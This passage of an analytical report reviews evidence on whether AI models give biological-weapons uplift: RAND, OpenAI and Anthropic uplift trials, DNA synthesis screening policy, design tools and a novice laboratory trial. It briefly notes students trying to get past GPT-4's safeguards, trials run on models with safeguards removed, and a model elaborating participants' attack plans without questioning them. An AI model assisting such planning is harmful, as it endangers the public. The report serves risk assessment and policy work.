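OpenAI argues that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field it may be worse to miss a real danger. That is a fair point, but dropping the correction after seeing the results would make it too easy for researchers to find what they were looking for. It would be better to name total accuracy as the main measure before the trial begins and recruit enough people to test it. With 25 people in each arm, a single ordinary two-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. With the correction, the effect would have to be larger still to have the same chance of being detected.

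The experts seem to have gained more from GPT-4 than the students, but OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students who used GPT-4 had the standard version and spent considerable time trying to get past its safeguards. About 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards. The students were also older and more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

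The gain in completeness may partly reflect how people wrote their answers. An LLM tends to produce long lists, while someone using a search engine may find a detail but not write it down. A grader who counts details would then give the AI group a higher score even if both groups understood the task equally well. This could happen in any trial that grades written work.

Other features of the trial may have hidden some of GPT-4's value. The model could not browse the web or analyse data, and some people who had access to it never used it. OpenAI also found that dangerous biological information was easier to obtain online than it had expected, so the model had less to add. It concluded that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information.

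### Anthropic's trials from 2025 onwards

In 2025, Anthropic's trials moved from general questions to longer planning exercises. In March, the company reported that novices had written somewhat better plans with its model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May, it described further trials with Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

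The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the trials' design. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then more than a year old.

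Trials with groups this small can reliably detect only very large effects. With nine people in each of two groups, an ordinary two-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks, the company considered these trials alongside expert assessments and automated tests. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

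In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in two trials with biologists who had doctorates but no experience with weapons or defence. In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. The scoring system included 18 possible "critical failures", any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports the following results.

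| Participants | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that those with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols. If this means statistically significant in a two-sided test, the difference between groups of 6 and 12 must have been larger than about one standard deviation. This result is stronger evidence of uplift than either of the 2024 studies provides. However, no participant wrote a complete protocol, and all but two made at least four critical errors. The best protocol had two critical errors, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

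Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than those with the older Opus 4.5, so the averages do not show steady progress from one model to the next. The difference could be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours instead of three. It could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people. A gap of one or two errors between any two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

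Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it. This result is only suggestive because it rests on five runs, but the biologists may have added little to what the model could already write.

The other trial was closer to RAND's. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for causing a biological catastrophe. Anthropic describes no control group. Outside experts graded the plans and judged none to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those from earlier models. In several cases, the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

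In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user, almost the same mix as RAND's red cells. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquisition and production. Anthropic found critical gaps in all five plans. It again describes no control group, and RAND's experience suggests treating the teams' own estimates with caution.

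A peaceful exercise in the same system card provided stronger evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease with the help of Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

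Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is plausible, but no team worked without AI, so the exercise does not show how large that advantage was to begin with. For the same reason, the estimate of 72.5 days is the graders' opinion. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance.

### Why the results changed

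The results moved from a slight disadvantage in RAND's study to a clear benefit in Anthropic's protocol trial. The trials differed in many ways, so this change is not a reliable measure of progress in AI.

| Trial | Participants | Were safeguards active? | Internet-only group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Yes | 4 teams | 3.30 with an LLM, 3.52 without, out of 9 |
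| OpenAI, experts | 50 individuals | No | 25 people | Accuracy 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, out of 10 |
| OpenAI, students | 50 individuals | Yes | 25 people | Accuracy 0.25 points higher with GPT-4, out of 10 |
| Anthropic, protocol trial with Mythos Preview | 12 individuals with the model | No | 6 people | Significantly better protocols than the control group, none complete |
| Anthropic, scenario trial with Mythos Preview | 10 individuals | No | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
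| Anthropic, scenario trial with Mythos 5 | 5 teams of three | No | None described | Moderate to high uplift by teams' own account, critical gaps in every plan |

Models became stronger. Mythos Preview could search the web and use research tools, while the GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial could do neither. Removing the safeguards probably mattered too, since refusals had slowed down both RAND's teams and OpenAI's students. A trial without safeguards estimates how much a model could help someone who removes or defeats them, and one with safeguards comes closer to what an ordinary user would get. Both are useful, but comparing one with the other exaggerates how much the models themselves have improved.

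The tasks also differed. An LLM can help with a protocol for a published procedure by collecting and organising existing knowledge. A complete attack plan requires people to choose between approaches, recognise bad ideas and make the biology fit the operation. Anthropic's clearest positive result came from the protocol task. In its scenario trials, which required more judgement, none of the plans was good enough, as in RAND's trials. The difference between tasks may explain the results as much as the difference between models does.

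Participants had different amounts of time and training. A RAND team could work for 240 hours, compared with 16 for a biologist in Anthropic's trials. People with more time can find more on the internet, which leaves less for an LLM to add. A short trial may therefore show a large benefit that would shrink if both groups had several weeks. But people with more time can also learn to use the model better, and only a trial that varied the time could show which effect is larger.

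An "internet only" control group has become harder to define because search engines now include AI features. OpenAI had to prohibit its control group from using them as early as 2024. Anthropic said in 2026 that it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much AI has added in total, but it does not show how much a new model adds for someone who can already use last year's.

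Developers ran most of the later trials on their own models. They chose the tasks and decided which results would count as worrying, although outside experts often did the grading. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a reassuring result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a system card from September 2026, agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. But it objected that this finding relied heavily on subjective judgements by perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Anthropic had judged that the same model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

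Gryphon Scientific worked on both 2024 studies. It helped design RAND's study and supplied 18 of the participants, and it wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's. The two studies are therefore less independent than they appear, though this does not make either result wrong.

### What a better plan means for a real attack

The chances of success at each step of a protocol multiply, as they do across the stages of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 critical points in Anthropic's protocol task are equally difficult and independent. With an average of 6.6 failures, a protocol would pass all 18 about 3 times in 10,000. With an average of 4.3, it would do so about 7 times in 1,000, which is 27 times as often, but more than 99 percent of protocols would still fail at least one point.

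Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. On the same assumptions, an average of exactly 1.8 would mean that about 15 percent of protocols passed every point. In practice the points are not independent, and a person who notices an error can correct it, so these figures do not estimate anyone's chance of success. They show why a modest fall in the average number of failures could matter, and why developers should track the number of nearly complete protocols as well as the average.

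Even with an error-free protocol, most of the work would remain. Anthropic notes that the procedure is difficult even for experts with perfect instructions. It also says that it could not test whether its later model's designs would work. Graders can spot known mistakes, but they may miss a problem that would appear only in the laboratory, or reject an unusual idea that would have worked.

Trials may also underestimate what determined people could do. An attacker could work for months, return to the model after each failure and consult several models, whereas trial participants have a deadline and usually only one attempt. But participants also have advantages that an attacker may lack. Many have doctorates, organisers train them to use the model, and they do not have to hide their work from colleagues, suppliers or the police.

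Experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most useful in the fields they knew least about, but one warned that this might be because they could not see its errors there. In Anthropic's trials, participants with doctorates but no weapons or defence background could not produce a plan without critical flaws, even with Mythos Preview. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic described the model as a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". So far, the planning trials give more reason to worry that AI will save time for people with relevant expertise than that it will replace that expertise for people who have none.

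## Does AI make dangerous biological material easier to obtain or design?

An attacker can write a plan alone but usually has to get materials and equipment from someone else. A supplier can ask who the customer is, refuse the order or call the police. Acquisition is therefore a chokepoint, a stage that most attackers must pass through and that defenders can watch. AI seems to have helped little with acquisition so far. The teams that planned attacks with Claude Mythos 5 reported that it helped them least with acquisition and production.

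In April 2026 the New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to buy raw genetic material, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. This shows that some models will discuss how to obtain such material, but not that anyone would have received it. A supplier that checks its orders can still refuse a buyer, and the buyer's knowledge doesn't make refusal harder. The more serious worry is that AI could produce new designs that the checks miss.

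### How synthesis screening works

Many laboratories order DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) from companies that make them to order. The customer sends a sequence as a text file and receives the physical molecule. Nearly all of this trade serves research and medicine. But The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress* notes that scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA. The companies could therefore also supply an attacker without meaning to.

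Synthesis screening is meant to keep dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it. The supplier's software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks whether the customer looks suspicious before filling, delaying or rejecting the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

Both checks matter because malicious orders are rare. Suppose that 10 in every million orders are malicious, and that the software flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000, and only nine or ten of those would be malicious. Refusing all 10,000 would hold up a lot of legitimate research, so the supplier has to find out who the customers are and why they want the material.

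Suppliers can reduce the risk further by reporting suspicious orders as well as refusing them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set two targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were met and the second applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who approached three suppliers at random would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that missed it. If the first refusal led to a report and the police stopped the buyer, that chance would fall to 28 percent.

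Screening DNA against known sequences works best when a threat resembles something already in the database. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA manufacturer's opinion article in The Scientist, warns that this approach becomes less reliable as AI helps scientists create sequences unlike anything in nature. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in the journal Science that screening tools had missed some AI-redesigned proteins. Screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study is good evidence that screening software needs regular testing and updates, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could have made a weapon, because the researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous.

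AI may also improve the checks. The company Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to the Homeland Security News Wire round-up *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

### Who has to screen

Governments can issue voluntary guidance on synthetic nucleic acid screening, as the United Kingdom has done; make screening a condition of public funding, as the United States has done; or require it by law, as the European Commission has proposed. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three approaches for Europe.

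| | Position in 2026 | Whom it binds | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life science funding | Bills to cover all suppliers |
| European Union | National rules that differ or do not exist | Depends on the country | Mandatory screening under a Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody | Possible legislation |

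The US government issued its first guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice. Industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. Researchers with such funding had to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from companies that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, part of the US health department.

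An executive order of 5 May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement came 15 months after the deadline. In the meantime, it was unclear what suppliers had to do. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that a stricter federal standard would apply from 13 October. It would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

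The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers.

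The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The 2024 framework dealt with their sale. Under the new policy, the machines must block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

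*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting, says that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new machines but not those already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic.

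The rules apply only to people who receive federal money, which is their main weakness against nonstate actors, since a cult or a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy directly covers a university insider, but it can stop most other attackers only if suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that they will. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

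Two bills would go further. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would set up a testbed at NIST for biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes how the bill would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. On 12 November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

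An open letter of 3 June 2026 had asked Congress to act sooner and impose a legal duty to screen orders and keep records, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with life scientists, security experts and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA, according to one of the organisers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

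The breadth of support is impressive, but some signatories had a commercial interest. ChinaTalk observes that the cost of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly on AI developers. Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that imposed the same cost on their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks of US policy in this area. These interests don't make the signatories' argument wrong, but they are a reason for someone other than the suppliers to write and test the standards.

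National screening rules in the European Union are "divergent or absent", according to the European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act. The Act would require suppliers to verify who their customers are and why they need products of concern, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act Proposal* (2026). The duties would extend to benchtop machines, and an advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

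The Commission cited "political urgency" and skipped the full impact assessment that normally precedes a proposal of this size, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025). Some stakeholders worried that this left too little time to consider alternatives. RAND's cost–benefit analysis, the first to quantify the options at European level, supplies part of the missing assessment.

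The United Kingdom published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The government said in a policy paper that wider access to synthetic DNA might present "a small increase in biosecurity risk". The guidance was voluntary, as the science minister, Lord Vallance, confirmed in a parliamentary answer in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times. One option was to amend existing legislation to make suppliers check that customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

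National laws can reach only part of the market. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and argues that screening belongs on the agenda of US–China talks on AI. That figure counts companies rather than the amount of DNA they make. Hopkins thinks the size of the US market could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep American customers. This would work less well for suppliers with few American customers.

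### What biological design tools have achieved

Researchers from Stanford and the nonprofit Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes, or complete sets of genetic instructions, of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Science published the study on 6 August 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that the work could help scientists develop new treatments.

A genome is harder to design than a single protein because its parts must work together for the virus to copy itself. The researchers made and tested the viruses and found that the designs worked, which is stronger evidence than a model's own prediction. AI can therefore help design complete, functioning viruses.

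The result does not show that AI can design a new human pathogen. A virus that infects people has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and, to cause a pandemic, spread from person to person. Researchers can safely test a bacterial virus in a dish, but they have no comparable test for whether a new virus would spread through a human population. They therefore cannot confirm that such a design works, or easily learn from designs that fail.

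The study also came from two well-equipped research institutions. Many design tools are free to download, but the people who have shown what the tools can do are mostly specialists with laboratories.

### Would design tools favour large teams?

Some see biological design as the larger future danger, because a new agent could be worse than any existing one and harder to recognise. In an article summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's round-up, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, says AI "can already design novel biological threats". The same outlet's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that design tools and the spread of DNA synthesis have already changed the threat, and that border officers lack standard procedures for identifying suspect material.

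The commission claims more than the virus study can support. If "design" means proposing a sequence that might be harmful, AI can probably do it, but so could many biologists without AI. If it means producing a sequence that would work as a weapon, somebody would have to make and test the sequence to know whether AI had succeeded.

Sceptics therefore emphasise validation, which means testing whether a design does what the model predicts. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* points out that making, testing and using a biological agent still takes equipment, knowledge and other resources that most people do not have. On this view, design tools mainly help governments and large laboratories. Montague's argument that only highly resourced actors could develop an agent with global consequences supports the same conclusion.

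How much the tools favour large teams depends partly on how often the tools' designs work. Suppose a small team can test 10 designs, a large team can test 100, and each design has the same independent chance of working.

| Share of designs that work | Small team's chance of at least one success | Large team's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

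In this example, which uses invented figures, the large team is more than six times as likely to succeed when only 1 percent of designs work, but has almost no advantage when 20 percent work. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong while tools are unreliable, but it would weaken as the tools improved because better predictions would partly replace laboratory capacity.

The example assumes that both teams can make the designs, test them and recognise a success, which takes laboratory skill that few nonstate groups have. It also assumes a clear test, but if nobody can measure a trait safely, even a large team would not know which designs had worked. A group that wanted mass casualties would have good reason to choose a known agent over an uncertain new one.

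Both sides have reason to support synthesis screening, since most people who wanted to make a new design would need a supplier. But screening that relies on resemblance to known threats will become less useful if design tools improve. Screening is moving towards judging sequences by their function, which addresses this problem, but function is difficult to predict, and suppliers would need standards they could apply to ordinary orders.

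### AI agents and the skill requirement

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks and operates other software or equipment itself. If agents could choose design tools, run them and judge the results, people without specialist training might be able to use tools that now require it.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks provided some evidence in 2026 when they connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, the system tested more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients for producing a standard protein. The cost per gram fell about 40 percent, from $698 to $422, Hindustan Times reports. These figures cover the ingredients but not the robots or the staff, who still had to keep the laboratory running.

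The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can use laboratory results to improve a process under favourable conditions. The process already existed, success was easy to measure, and the system could make thousands of attempts. A small group trying to develop a weapon in secret would probably have none of these advantages.

Anthropic's announcement that Claude had designed working protein binders is more relevant to design, but neither demonstration compared novices with and without an agent. They show what the systems could do for companies with experts and equipment, but not how much less an individual user would need to know.

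Agents could make design tools easier to run, since this is largely a software task and current models are good at those. They could still leave users with the harder task of judging the output, because a design may look convincing but fail. An expert can discard poor designs before paying to make them, while a novice may not be able to recognize them.

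## Does AI help people do the laboratory work?

Laboratory tests show whether people's experiments work, which graders cannot determine from a written plan. AI systems now outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but they have not clearly helped people do the laboratory work itself. In the one large randomised trial, novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

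### Tacit knowledge

A protocol may include an instruction to check that cells look healthy, but a beginner who has never seen healthy cells will struggle to follow it. Tacit knowledge fills such gaps. Some of it is know-how that experienced people could explain but rarely write down, such as the usual reasons an experiment fails. The rest is manual and visual skill that comes with practice, such as keeping samples free of contamination.

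Many specialists see tacit knowledge as the main barrier to biological weapons, partly because other barriers look lower. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) contrast biology with nuclear weapons, which governments can restrict by controlling scarce fissile material. Biological work uses common equipment and naturally abundant materials, so skill matters more. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that having the genetic material is not enough to produce a virus.

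If this view is right, an LLM can help a novice only to the extent that it can replace a teacher. It can explain a step, suggest why something failed and comment on a photograph, but it cannot guide someone's hand or notice a mistake that the person does not mention.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical know-how with 322 written questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts answered parts of it in 2025 and averaged 22 percent. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, almost twice the score of virologists answering questions in their own fields. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top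 virologists.

The scoring understates how accurately people and models judge individual statements, because each question lists between four and ten statements and they must identify all the correct ones. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would get the whole question right only 22 percent of the time (0.78^6 ≈ 0.22). With 91 percent accuracy on each statement, they would score 57 percent. On these assumptions, the models make fewer than half as many errors per statement as experts, which is impressive but less dramatic than the scores suggest. A model that scores 60 percent still makes at least one mistake on four questions in ten.

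A model's high score does not show that a novice can make use of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of them, who had no scientific background, answered the written questions over two months, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, mostly one task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could use several leading models from 2025.

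Novices with LLMs did better on seven of the eight sets. Overall, their accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is a large gain. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with LLMs and 5.1 percent with only the internet, while experts scored 22.2 percent. The internet-only score is about what random guessing would earn on the shorter questions, which have four statements and a one in 16 chance of a completely correct guess. These questions were therefore almost impossible for novices with only a search engine, but LLMs brought them up to the experts' level. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question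 and could not use LLMs. An expert with an LLM might have done better than either group.

The exception was a virology design task on which the internet-only group scored slightly higher than the LLM group, 58.2 percent against 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they think this meant participants had to read the source but not search for it. Part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help, which also affected the result, so it is only weak evidence that LLMs help novices partly by finding the right source.

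Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices with LLMs scored 25.3 percent. One reason may be that the novices did not know when to trust the models' answers. About 83 percent tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing those from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

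Deferring to the models works well in a test where they usually do better than the person, but it offers no protection when the models are wrong. Participants with LLMs were more confident than the others, but were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain. A confident mistake matters more in a laboratory than in a written test, because it may waste a week's work and the person may not know which step caused the failure.

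### The eight-week laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger laboratory test in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in the same month as Zhang's study. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to test AI's biosecurity risk empirically.

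The trial involved 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were not typical members of the public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

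Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. For each task, the organisers stated the goal and left participants to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. Participants could try as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions.

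The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the organisers kept them separate and used harmless materials so that nobody assembled a process for making a dangerous virus.

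Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. This prevented them from choosing whichever result looked most interesting afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
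| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The main result is based on nine people who completed the core tasks, four with LLMs and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The LLM group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, which is consistent with a small benefit but does not establish one.

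### A doubling could have gone unnoticed

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so 153 participants were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. If LLMs doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, then on average five people in the internet group and ten in the LLM group would have succeeded. That result would have given a one-sided P-value of about 0.15, well short of significance. With five completions in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant.

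The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with LLMs cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters and with LLMs more than doubling it. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points, which had a confidence interval of −9.9 to +6.9. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12 percent of participants would succeed with the internet and 27 percent with LLMs, a gain of 15 points. The results are hard to reconcile with a gain that large. They are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make large numbers of novices competent at laboratory work within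 eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

Tacit knowledge made the work hard, but some novices in the internet group acquired enough of it in 39 sessions, without a teacher or AI, when someone else provided the laboratory, materials and time. Five people with almost no experience completed all three core tasks. More than half of the group completed the cell culture task, which specialists had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

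### Cell culture and partial progress

The cell culture result is easy to overstate. Among everyone who entered the trial, success rates with and without LLMs did not differ significantly (P = 0.059). The difference became significant only when Hong and colleagues limited the analysis to the 128 people who had attended nearly all the sessions, among whom 79.7 percent succeeded with LLMs and 62.5 percent without (P = 0.025). They nevertheless write in their discussion that LLM access improved performance on this task.

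Leaving people out after random assignment can make two groups less comparable, because those who stay may differ from those who leave. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they checked only for a benefit from LLMs. A two-sided test of the full group would have given a P-value of about 0.1. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. The evidence on speed is somewhat stronger. The LLM group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), but this was an exploratory measure, and there was no clear difference in speed for the other core tasks.

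After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effects are given the data and some starting assumptions. The model also accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that LLMs would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that the true effect was positive. If 12 percent of people complete a task unaided, a 1.4-fold improvement would raise that to about 17 percent.

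This is the trial's most useful single estimate of uplift, but it deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers designed the analysis after it was clear that completion rates were low. It also covers only one task at a time in an equipped laboratory, so it does not measure how much LLMs raise the chance of making a dangerous virus, let alone of carrying out an attack.

The LLM group also got further through the tasks that people did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the LLM group than of the comparison group reached each step except the final one in DNA assembly. These steps are not independent evidence, however. If more people start a task, more will usually reach its later steps too, so a single early advantage can be counted many times.

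The eight-week trial was too short to show what the LLM group's extra progress would have led to. If people stopped because they ran out of time, the LLM group might have completed more tasks in a longer trial. If they stopped at a step that the models could not help with, the internet group might have caught up.

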